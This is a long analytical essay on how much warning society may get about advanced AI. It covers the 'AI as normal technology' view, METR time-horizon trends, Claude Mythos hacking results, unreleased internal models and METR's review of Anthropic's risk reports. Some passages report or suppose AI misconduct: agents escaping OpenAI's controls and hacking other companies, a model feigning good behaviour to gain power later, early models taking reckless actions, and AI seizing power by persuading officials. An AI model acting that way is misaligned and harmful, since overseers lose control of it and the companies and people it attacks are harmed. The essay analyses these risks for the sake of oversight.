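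The countries could also agree to share the prize. In the numerical example where the harm from a disaster is set at 100, guaranteeing the loser 40% of the prize would raise the racing threshold from 12.5 to 62.5, the point at which deployment becomes worthwhile for the two countries together. Tan thinks a warning shot would slow the race only if it were severe enough to bring about such an agreement or heavy consequences for whoever deployed an unsafe system.

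## The view that AI will spread slowly, like earlier technologies

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change the economy and society over decades, because people and organisations take that long to learn how to use a new technology. They don't think there is a finish line like the one in Tan's model, where the first country to deploy AGI wins a prize. If they are right, nobody has to recognise AI's importance by a particular date, and most people will learn how important it is by using it at work.

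The word "normal" is easy to misunderstand, because Narayanan and Kapoor apply it even to electricity and the internet. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) compares AI's eventual impact to that of the industrial revolution. They therefore agree that AI will be transformative in Karnofsky's sense, but they reject the picture of AI as a separate species that could escape human control. They present their account as the median outcome and give no probabilities.

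### From a new method to a changed workplace

The phrase "AI progress" can refer to better methods, better products or wider use, and Narayanan and Kapoor think each moves at its own speed. Slides by Narayanan, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, set out the stages roughly as follows:

| Stage | Example | How to measure it | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd around popular ideas |
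| Applications | An AI code editor | Trials of how much a product helps its users | Capable systems are often unreliable |
| Early adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Surveys | People need time to learn, and mistakes can be dangerous |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators | Organisations, laws and norms have to change |

Fast progress in methods may be weak evidence about the later stages. GPT-4 reportedly scored among the top 10% of people taking the bar exam, but preparing legal filings matters more to the profession than answering exam questions. It is also much harder to test, because a filing has no single correct answer. Someone who follows benchmarks could therefore expect AI to transform legal work years before it does.

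Safety concerns slow the development of AI applications because AI often has to learn from real use. The program AlphaZero became better than any human at chess within hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improve through practice, but their development took over two decades. Their mistakes can kill people, so developers could expand testing only a little at a time. Even where nobody can get hurt, AI may have to learn separately in each workplace, because much of what an organisation knows is unwritten.

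This view's main example of slow adaptation is the electrification of factories. Early factories had one large steam engine, which drove overhead shafts connected by belts to machines packed close together. As Newport explains in *On the Dynamo and Email*, owners at first tried to fit electric motors into this arrangement, often by replacing the steam engine with one. The better design gave each machine its own small motor, but it took decades to become standard. Owners also had to rearrange their buildings around the flow of production, give workers more autonomy, and hire and train them differently. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first central power station, electricity hardly showed in the productivity figures.

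### Learning AI's importance through use

If most obstacles lie outside the laboratory, no single model can transform the economy on the day of its release. Narayanan agrees that AGI is already here in the sense that existing models could transform the economy even if they never improved. He expects that transformation to take a couple of decades, while people make the models more dependable, connect them to existing systems and rewrite regulations. He rejects the idea of a race to AGI because a country that reached a milestone first would gain little unless its businesses could use the result.

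On this view, recognition comes one profession at a time. Programmers discover what AI can do from their own work, and lawyers and doctors may learn the same thing years apart. Each group's experience is fairly public, because colleagues and customers can see the tools in use, but no event tells all of society at once. Such an event would also be less necessary. Suppose AI takes 240 months to spread through hospitals, regulators recognise a serious fault after 60, and a rule takes another 36 to work. If the point of no return comes only when the spread is complete, they have 144 months to spare:

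240 − 60 − 36 = 144

Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to discover AI's dangers in much the same way. They imagine a robot sent to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it ignores traffic laws or steals the paperclips, its owners will shut it down long before anyone puts it in charge of a factory. An AI that behaved well in minor jobs to gain power later, as Yudkowsky feared, would pass this test. Narayanan and Kapoor treat such deception as an engineering problem, and point out that developers can inspect a model's internal workings and use other AI systems to help detect it.

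Examples given by proponents of this view suggest that people learn from using a technology only when they can trace the harm it causes. The self-driving company Cruise lost its licence and fell behind its more cautious rival Waymo. Social media companies faced much less pressure, because it is hard to show that a recommendation algorithm caused a particular harm, and researchers still disagree about the effects. If AI's worst effects are as hard to trace as those of social media, even 20 years of use might not produce agreement about them.

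### Why they prefer resilience to drastic measures

Narayanan and Kapoor don't want governments to base policy on estimates of the chance of catastrophe. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car accident from many similar accidents, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the rules. Nobody has comparable records or a precise model for AI.

"AI as Normal Technology" argues that research can reduce uncertainty about AI's risks. In early 2025 astronomers gave an asteroid about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements settled the question. The paper sees catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI causes a disaster by acting against its developers' intentions, as a similar case, because the true risk may turn out to be zero. It therefore recommends that governments treat gathering evidence as a goal in itself. They could, for example, require reports of harmful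 incidents, protect whistleblowers, and fund research on how criminals actually use AI.

Meanwhile, they favour resilience, the capacity to limit harm and recover from it. Some measures, such as better cyber defences and more technical expertise in government, would help whatever AI turns out to be. Others would help if one view is right but do harm if the other is. Restricting powerful models to a few companies might help contain a superintelligence, but it would concentrate power and leave everyone dependent on the same few systems. Releasing models openly would spread power but could make a superintelligence harder to control. For now, they cautiously favour open release, and they say governments should be ready to change course.

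Narayanan adds in his slides that restrictions make shocks more sudden when they do occur. For example, if a closely guarded model leaks, hospitals and banks may have to defend against its abilities without having practised against weaker versions. Keeping a model secret for safety could therefore remove the warning that gradual progress would have provided.

A reviewer in Jotwell, a journal for legal scholars, also infers from the essay that anything people do now to prepare for superintelligence will turn out to be badly aimed. The reviewer notes that this counts against laws like the California bill that Newsom vetoed, but not against laws on present harms such as deepfakes.

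### Whether software can escape the factory's timetable

A company can give every employee a chatbot in an afternoon, whereas factory owners had to rebuild their factories to make good use of electricity. The essay acknowledges that 40% of American adults adopted generative AI within two years of its first mass-market release, compared with 20% for personal computers within three years. But it notes that computers cost far more, and that people may use a chatbot for only a few minutes a week. *AI and jobs* (2025), a review of the evidence, similarly suggests that AI has had modest effects on employment and productivity so far because organisations adjust slowly.

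A more serious possibility is that very capable AI will do the reorganising itself, which electric motors could not do. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes the argument that such systems could adapt to each organisation, learn on the job and solve the problems that delay their own use. In *AI is not a normal technology* (2026), the blogger theahura argues that developers could automate any human task, including managing other AIs, by paying enough people to record themselves doing it.

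Narayanan replied in 2026 that recent gains in capability have not brought comparable gains in reliability. His team tested models that three leading companies had released over about two years, and found that accuracy rose dramatically but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. Standard benchmarks give the same 70% score to an agent that succeeds every time on 70% of tasks and to one that has a 30% chance of failing at any task. A company can safely give the first agent the tasks it always completes, but somebody has to check everything the second agent does.

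He also argues that when one stage of a job gets faster, the other stages still have to be done. Coding and debugging make up perhaps a third of a software engineer's job, and the rest includes deciding what to build and taking responsibility for the result. If AI made the coding and debugging ten times faster, the whole job would still take 70% as long as before (2/3 + 1/30).

This calculation assumes that people keep the other two-thirds. In an interview quoted in *AI Links, 7/18/2026* (Kling, 2026), Narayanan said that AI will do any task that people can specify precisely. He expects people to keep the work that nobody can specify, because they won't trust AI with "unknown unknowns". That is partly a prediction about what people will choose, but a company losing customers to a more automated rival may feel it has to automate that work too. Narayanan accepts that keeping people in control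 will take politics and regulation.

### Attackers who need nobody's permission

Slow adoption by hospitals and law firms does not stop criminals from using AI to cause harm. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) accepted that AI was changing the labour market slowly but was much more worried about cyberattacks and biological weapons. He argued that AI's dangerous abilities can surprise even its developers, and that this could justify extraordinary government action, such as stopping companies from selling some products.

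The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, the authors' May 2026 reply, concedes that attackers don't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. Their confidence about misuse rests instead on the argument that defenders can gain as much from AI as attackers do. For years, automated tools have been better than people at finding some software flaws. Anyone could download them, but defenders had better access to their own systems and used the tools to fix flaws first. Someone planning a biological attack would still need materials, equipment and practical skill, and governments can make these harder to get.

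The authors admit that such transitions can be painful. In the early years of the internet, 15-year-olds could bring down leading websites. They expect AI to put schools, hospitals and power grids at real risk, and they estimate that restrictions would keep dangerous abilities out of general circulation for a few months at most. Suppose officials recognise a new hacking ability six months before criminals can get it, and hospitals need 24 months to strengthen their systems:

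6 − 24 = −18

The decades that AI takes to spread through the economy don't add to the time available for building resilience, which has to exist before the dangerous ability does. The authors describe the American government as poor at the legislation, funding and coordination that resilience requires. They warn that if it doesn't improve, it may be forced into the drastic measures they oppose. On this point they are close to Soares, who also doubted that governments would prepare in time.

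### AI companies as their own customers

The companies that build AI can use it in their own research without most of the delays the essay describes. They already have the code and the computers, and they can often test an idea without a customer's agreement or a regulator's approval. An intelligence explosion could therefore begin while most other businesses are still learning to use chatbots.

In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor thought AI would take over AI research gradually, with no sudden moment when self-improvement began. They also thought the speed of research had little direct effect on AI's impact, because benefits and risks come mainly from deployment. Narayanan took a more qualified position in July 2026, saying the framework was correct "unless and until" something like recursive self-improvement makes future impacts look very different from past ones.

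He still doubted that self-improvement would automatically lead to superintelligence or a transformed economy. "Self-improvement" might describe a system that tries thousands of small adjustments and keeps those that work, or one that replaces hundreds of thousands of researchers around the world. Even the second kind of system would face limits outside the laboratory. A new medical treatment, for example, often needs trials with thousands of people that last 10 to 15 years.

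Clinical trials would delay a cure much more than they would delay an attempt to take power. An AI might be able to take power just by persuading the right officials, as in Kokotajlo's scenario. Narayanan and Kapoor's answer depends heavily on their prediction that AI will not be meaningfully better than trained people at persuading anyone to act against their own interests. Their essay also leaves out military AI, which a government could adopt in secret and which may matter most in a conflict between countries.

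### What would count for or against the view

Rapid improvement in AI models is not evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's thesis. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025), they told readers who had been won over by disappointment with GPT-5 that they might have misunderstood the thesis. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expected capabilities to keep improving quickly.

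Rapid adoption in important work would be evidence against this view. Narayanan says that, for now, an AI agent can be general-purpose, work without supervision or handle high-stakes tasks, but cannot do all three at once. If hospitals and banks came to rely on agents that could, within a year or two of a new model's release and without reorganising first, the comparison with electricity would look wrong. "AI as Normal Technology" also predicts that AI won't clearly outperform trained teams of people at forecasting elections. If it did, the paper's account of human abilities would look wrong too.

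A calm economy is only weak evidence that AI will spread slowly, because Yudkowsky also expected fairly ordinary economic growth until very late. The same applies to the finding in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (Vinsel, 2026) that people are taking up generative AI in "the most normal way imaginable". The evidence would be stronger if an AI company automated nearly all its research and other industries still took many years to change. Defences would also have to keep up as dangerous abilities became widely available.

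Narayanan and Kapoor are trying to gather evidence on self-improvement. Narayanan described a test that gives AI agents a few thousand dollars and a research problem that a human team has studied but not yet published, so the agents can't copy the answer. Judges who have spent months on the problem assess the agents' work. Kapoor and colleagues report that in the first results, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the agents' papers. *At a glance* describes this as early evidence from two case studies, published in August 2026. The sample is small and the technology is changing fast, and the team plans to repeat the tests as models improve. A company could still pass the threshold with a model it had not released for outsiders to test.

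## Whether capabilities grow gradually enough to be seen coming

Hackers and AI companies can use AI without waiting for other businesses to adopt it, so how much warning everyone else gets depends on how predictably AI itself improves.

The best-known measure of capability growth is the time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate. The evaluation group METR introduced it in March 2025, when the best public models had a time horizon of about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks. The time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows about tenfold each year.

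### How a smooth curve can surprise people

A full-time employee works about 167 hours a month. At METR's rate, the time horizon would grow from 27 hours to a working month in 2.63 doublings:

log₂(167 ÷ 27) × 3.6 ≈ 2.63 × 3.6 ≈ 9.5 months

That would be around September 2027, sooner than most legislatures could pass a law and bring it into force. If a law takes 36 months, the time horizon could double ten times in that period, from 27 hours to about 14 years of full-time work, though the trend may well not last that long. Even in the 180 days that the FRONTIER Act would give officials to write minimum requirements, the time horizon could triple.

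Steady improvement can also have sudden effects, because many tasks fail if any one step fails. Suppose a cyberattack has ten steps, and an AI has the same independent chance of success at each. At 80% per step, it completes 11% of attacks (0.8^10). At 90% it completes 35%, and at 99% it completes 90%. People who test only single steps would see scores rise gradually from 80% to 99% as the AI went from usually failing to usually succeeding at whole attacks.

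Long projects might become possible just as suddenly. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), a forecaster at METR, points out that most software projects lasting many months are collections of tasks lasting a few weeks. Once AI can reliably do 80-hour tasks, some systems might manage projects of any size by dividing them among the others. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months. But if it did work, AI could go from week-long tasks to year-long projects with little in between.

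### What the time horizon covers

To find out how long a task is, METR usually pays skilled professionals to attempt it and averages the times of those who succeed. It then estimates how each AI's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The AI's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. A 27-hour time horizon therefore refers to tasks that take skilled people about 27 hours, not to how long the AI works alone. When AI agents complete a task, they are typically several times faster than people, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

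Like the benchmark scores that Narayanan criticised, a time horizon doesn't show how consistent an AI is. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The tasks in METR's main series come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They have clear instructions and answers that a computer can check. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, but at very different levels. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where companies can train models on tasks with answers that a computer can check.

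AI does worse at work that needs judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Someone who knew only the 27-hour figure would overestimate how close AI is to running a research programme.

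AI performance on ordinary office work may also lag behind the benchmark. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with data from OpenAI and Google about their own work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's.

If AI improved tenfold a year on both the benchmark and real work, the 33-fold gap between them would give employers about 18 months of notice. But Naam argues that OpenAI's internal time horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations implied. If so, the gap is widening, and people who watch the benchmark may expect changes at work too soon.

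### Where the measure is becoming unreliable

METR had to build new tasks because the old ones were becoming too easy for the best models. By May 2026 it warned that time-horizon estimates above 16 hours were unreliable. Cotra notes that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Long tasks are also hard to time. As of January, METR (2026) had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the times for the rest.

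The growth rate is more certain than the time horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated METR's results to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could make the time horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. With an error that large, an estimate of 27 hours could mean a true time horizon anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. The date of a one-month time horizon would still move by only about four months in either direction, which would not help a legislature that needs three years to act.

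Some doublings of an AI's time horizon also take much less progress than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking two minutes. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A time horizon could rise rapidly from two minutes to 30 without any jump in what AI can do.

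### Jumps in the history of technology

AI Impacts looked for sudden accelerations in economic growth and for jumps in particular technologies. It measured each technological jump by how many years of progress at the previous rate had arrived at once. For example, if a record had been rising by two points a year and a new machine put it 60 points above the trend, that would be a 30-year jump.

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) examined 37 technological trends and found ten events that were each clearly worth more than a century of earlier progress. The first nuclear weapons were one, because they were far more powerful for their weight than earlier explosives. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) also lists 53 smaller or less certain jumps.

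These figures exaggerate how common jumps are, because AI Impacts (2019) began with about ninety suggestions of changes that might have been sudden, many of them from people who answered questions on Facebook and Quora. *A prior for technological discontinuities* looked at 50 technologies, found 12 with big jumps, and guessed that closer study would confirm a third of them. That would be four in 50, and the paper says even this is probably too many.

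Measuring jumps in years of progress also suits slow technologies better than AI. At tenfold growth a year, a ten-year jump in the time horizon would multiply it by ten billion. If the time horizon rose tenfold overnight, from 27 hours to 270, that would count as only a one-year jump under AI Impacts' method, far too small for its list of large ones. Yet a one-year jump could use up all the time governments had left. The study is good evidence that technologies sometimes leap ahead, but its threshold is too high to include the jumps in AI that people most need to know about.

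### Claude Mythos and hacking

The clearest recent candidate for a jump is Claude Mythos Preview, a model capable of hacking that Anthropic gave to selected organisations in April 2026. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index. Most of the benchmarks test whether an AI can turn a known flaw into a working attack. Scores had risen in a roughly straight line since early 2025, and Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that line, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

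Observers took some time to agree that Mythos was exceptional. Some had compared GPT-5.5 with an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview. Others had used benchmarks on which both models scored close to the maximum, so the difference hardly showed. Harder tests later made the gap visible.

The evidence about finding flaws is less clear. Reports of serious flaws across 21 major organisations were 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models for this work, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with similar spending. Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw in curl, a heavily checked piece of internet software, and raised four false alarms. METR (2026) noted in August that the number of flaws known to have been exploited was growing much more slowly than the number of known flaws.

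*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, by the UK's AI Security Institute, calls the model a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Claude Mythos #3* that the model fits the earlier trend once one allows for its greater size and the time since previous models. He adds that the renewed ability to build larger models was effectively a break in the trend. *5 Takes on Mythos* describes a threshold effect, in which steady progress becomes dangerous once it passes a certain point.

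Seven months is tiny by the standards of AI Impacts' study, but it matters to people preparing defences. A hospital relying on the old trend would have expected this level of hacking ability in about November 2026, but it arrived in April. Limited release gave defenders some of that time back. The episode is consistent with mostly gradual progress in which any forecast can still be wrong by half a year or more.

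### The mathematical results of 2026

AI's progress in mathematics was much more abrupt. In July 2025 several AI models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that this shocked mathematicians, few of whom had expected models to become that good so quickly. But Olympiad problems have known answers, so it was unclear whether AI could do research.

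By August 2026, METR had counted only three problems from five well-known lists that people had solved with AI that year. On 6 October, OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the papers fully solve 63% of the problems and settle special cases of another 27%. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, used the company's internal models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics.

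djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, counts 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in the previous six months. That is more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, when the record for a single year was four.

AI's progress in mathematics looks less sudden when judged by what AI could do at each stage than by how many open problems it had solved. Leech and colleagues recall that five years earlier, AI struggled with primary school word problems. It then progressed to Olympiad problems, and then to research. People have already tried and failed to solve open problems, so AI could improve for years without solving any. Once it became better than people at finding proofs, it could solve many of them at about the same time. Even then, it solved only about 9% of the roughly 4,000 that OpenAI gave it.

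The results also came as a surprise because few people had checked what existing models could do. In August OpenAI announced that its unreleased Astra model had solved ten major problems. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, another of Mowshowitz's commentaries, quotes an observer who noted that two models already on sale had since proved one of the same results. In October each result took, on average, only about three hours of the computing power available to an ordinary ChatGPT Pro subscriber. A publicly available model can therefore have an ability for some time before anybody knows about it.

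These events partly support both sides of the takeoff debate. As Christiano expected, weaker versions came first, and everybody could see them. But the models that did well at the Olympiad had little immediate effect on research, which is closer to Yudkowsky's picture of precursors that change almost nothing. One mathematician quoted in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) had thought one of the October results was "complete science fiction". The site published more than 100 signed reactions within days, so mathematicians could quickly see that their colleagues had noticed too, but this shared recognition came only after the ability had arrived.

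### How well forecasters did

Christiano and Yudkowsky both gave odds on whether AI would be able to win a gold medal at the Olympiad by 2025. Christiano put the chance at 8% and Yudkowsky at 16% or more. AI did reach gold, and Yudkowsky had given this at least twice the probability, so someone who had considered the two equally reliable should now put at least two-thirds of their confidence in him on questions like this. The result is only modest evidence for his wider view, because he also thought AI probably would not win gold. It was also not a complete surprise by the time it came, since Google DeepMind's systems had scored one point short of gold in 2024.

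Other forecasters did worse. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert expected AI to win Olympiad gold in 2030. The median superforecaster, a person with an excellent record on other questions, expected it in 2035. Forecasts were even further off in the 2016 survey of 352 researchers that Yudkowsky cited in his fire alarm essay, where the median respondent expected AI to take about 34 years to match the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a contest for university students. AI that proves the Riemann hypothesis has passed that standard more than two decades early.

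People who extended recent trends came closer, at least over short periods. In January 2026, when the longest measured time horizon was about five hours, Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of 40. After Opus 4.6 arrived in February, she decided she had been much too conservative and raised her guess to over 100 hours. METR's November figure of 27 hours is much closer to her first forecast, but the comparison is rough because METR changed its tasks in between.

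Trends can also speed up. Using models from 2019 to 2025, METR first estimated that the time horizon doubled about every seven months. Anyone who extended that trend from one hour in March 2025 would have expected about seven hours by November 2026, roughly a quarter of what METR found. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated that the doubling time had fallen from about 185 days in 2024 to 135 in 2025, without any very large jumps. It is now about 110 days. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* reported in early 2026 that time horizons were growing tenfold a year and predicted that this pace would probably slow in 2026 or 2027, but it had not slowed by November 2026.

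Forecasters have therefore done fairly well at predicting benchmark scores a year ahead, but badly at predicting which particular things AI would be able to do. Cotra's January forecast was nearly right about the time horizon, but nobody could have used it to predict that the Riemann hypothesis would be resolved in November. Governments mostly need forecasts of particular abilities, such as designing a virus or breaking into a power grid, because those are what they have to prepare for.

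### Which measurements would favour each view

If METR's trend continues, the best public models should have a time horizon of about 85 hours in May 2027. If the doubling time returns to the old seven months, they would reach about 50 hours. A time horizon between 50 and about 150 hours (three months ahead of the trend) would be evidence that progress is gradual. A time horizon of 850 hours (a year ahead) would be strong evidence that progress can be abrupt, especially if the gain also appeared in fields other than programming.

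A single fall in the doubling time, from seven months to 3.6, could result from new training methods and more spending. If the doubling time fell below two months by late 2027 and kept falling, AI might be speeding up its own development, and forecasts based on past rates would come too late to be useful.

Tasks that need judgement may provide the best evidence on whether capabilities grow gradually, because AI is still so poor at them. METR's staff found no useful tests among those that models designed in 2026. People would have time to see this ability coming if the useful share rose to one in ten in the next round and three in ten in the one after, but not if it jumped from none to nearly all in a single release. The companies' own data could also help. If office work consistently trailed benchmarks by about 18 months, benchmarks would be a dependable early warning, whereas a long delay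 followed by a sudden catch-up would support the view that capabilities arrive abruptly.

These comparisons require tests that the best models can't already pass. Timing two people on each of 50 month-long tasks would take 16,700 hours of skilled work, or about eight years for one person. At the current rate of progress, METR would need those tasks by September 2027. Without them, it could report only that the best models were beyond what its tests could measure. Nobody outside the companies could then tell whether a model was slightly ahead of the trend or a year ahead.

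## Whether outsiders can see what AI companies have built

Harder tests would solve only part of this problem, because AI companies have stronger models than the ones they have released. The 27-hour time horizon that Kinniment and colleagues reported in November 2026 describes public models. Internal deployment is a company's use of an AI system for its own work, before or without public release. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026), Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues write that companies increasingly deploy highly capable models internally to automate AI research, with little outside oversight.

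### How steady progress can look sudden

Suppose the length of the tasks a company's best model can handle grows by 50% every two months, which is close to the rate METR measured. If the company releases each model when it is ready, the public sees a series of modest improvements. If it releases nothing for eight months, the public sees task length jump fivefold in a day (1.5^4 ≈ 5.1), while the company's staff have seen four increases of 50%.

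A fixed delay also hides more as progress speeds up. When the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, people who are 3.6 months behind see models with half the time horizon of the best internal ones. If the doubling time fell to 0.9 months because AI was doing the research, the same delay would mean they saw models with a sixteenth of the best internal time horizon. Outsiders could therefore end up far behind even if a company kept to its usual release schedule and concealed nothing on purpose.

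Companies delay release to test a model, to prepare safeguards, or because they think it too dangerous to sell. They may also have a better use for it. Computing power is scarce, so a company whose model is good at AI research may gain more by giving it research to do than by renting it to customers. Even a model already on sale can do more for its owner than for anyone else. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford's rough guess that companies run their AI on 10,000 times as much computing power as ordinary users do. (RSI is recursive self-improvement.)

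A public release gives outsiders evidence even if the company publishes nothing about the model, because customers find its faults and researchers test it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that internal deployment produces no such evidence. Tests of the public version may also reveal little about an internal version, because the internal one may have different settings and more access to the company's computers.

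### What companies held back in 2026

The best-documented case is Claude Mythos Preview, the model whose hacking ability was about seven months ahead of trend. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which describes the model's abilities and safety tests, staff began using an early version on 24 February. Early signs in training had worried Anthropic, so it first spent 24 hours checking whether the model might damage the company's own systems, a step it had never taken before.

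Anthropic announced the model on 7 April, 42 days after its staff began using it, and gave access only to selected organisations. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. Anthropic's staff had therefore used a model of this class for 105 days before the public could. At the rate METR estimates, the time horizon nearly doubles in that time.

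Anthropic disclosed a good deal about Mythos Preview, a model that most people couldn't buy. It reported that the model could find unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and exploit them without human help, and that early versions had occasionally taken reckless actions. It also concluded that AI was not yet producing two years of research progress in one year, but was less confident of this than it had been for any earlier model. Anthropic's own safety policy had not required it to withhold the model, and another company might have sold it, or kept it and told nobody.

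*Claude Mythos*, a commentary on the Mythos Preview system card, calls the model the first since GPT-2 that its developer at first withheld from the public entirely. OpenAI withheld GPT-2 in 2019 because it didn't know what effects the model might have. The commentary's claim can cover only models that outsiders know about.

By July, Anthropic's most capable model was an unreleased one that it identified only as "Model 2". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers both Model 2 and its predecessor, Mythos 5, which Anthropic considered only slightly less capable overall. OpenAI's Astra was also unreleased when OpenAI announced its mathematical results in August.

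News of what internal systems have done can take longer to come out. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) recount how AI agents began escaping OpenAI's controls in May, became widely active online in June and hacked other companies in July. OpenAI gave its first account at the end of July, and a METR investigation in August showed that events had been worse than this account suggested. All three writers campaign against developing such systems, but the delay of two months or more doesn't depend on their interpretation.

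### How much of the research AI is doing

If AI speeds up AI research, a company's models can advance well beyond what outsiders can see. The most detailed evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

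Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic has progressed 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR measured progress on an index that combines many benchmarks. When it included models from all developers, the estimate was only 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the speed-up. On a simple reading, Anthropic would be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's help.

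People who saw only public models could easily have missed the change. Mowshowitz notes that the public models' scores are compatible with a single jump at Mythos and no lasting increase in the speed of progress. That explanation no longer fits once Anthropic's unreleased models are added to the graph.

Another figure measures how much responsibility AI has. Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic whom Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, complained that Claude now "leads" 26% of the company's AI development tasks. Amodei answered that this was ordinary business. The figure counts tasks without weighing their importance, so it doesn't mean that AI does a quarter of the research. Benjamin Todd, a commentator, extrapolated from this one company's short record that Claude would lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027.

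Anthropic described the speed-up differently to different readers. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the public version of the August Risk Report stated that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version that METR read, Anthropic's central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was over two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators. These statements are consistent, but a reader of the public version would have been much more confident than a reader of the private one that a factor of two was still some way off.

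Anthropic then gave investors a stronger warning. Before a company sells shares to the public in the United States, it must file a description of its business risks. Anthropic wrote in its filing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration (quoted in Cotra 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). Its policy sets that threshold at twice the fastest sustained rate of progress from before AI contributed much, provided that AI is plausibly the cause. Cotra, who works at METR but did not see the redacted evidence, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it.

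METR's researchers reached a more cautious conclusion about earlier models. In their *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), they agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that these had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. They published the review on 5 November, 113 days after 15 July, which is longer than the time horizon takes to double.

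### What METR could check

METR's October 2026 review shows how much an outside check depends on what the company provides. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined Anthropic's argument that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions. They worked only from the internal version of that report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

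Their best guess was that the risk in July had indeed been low, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and less on Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. If they are right, the main reason to think the risk is low will disappear as the models improve.

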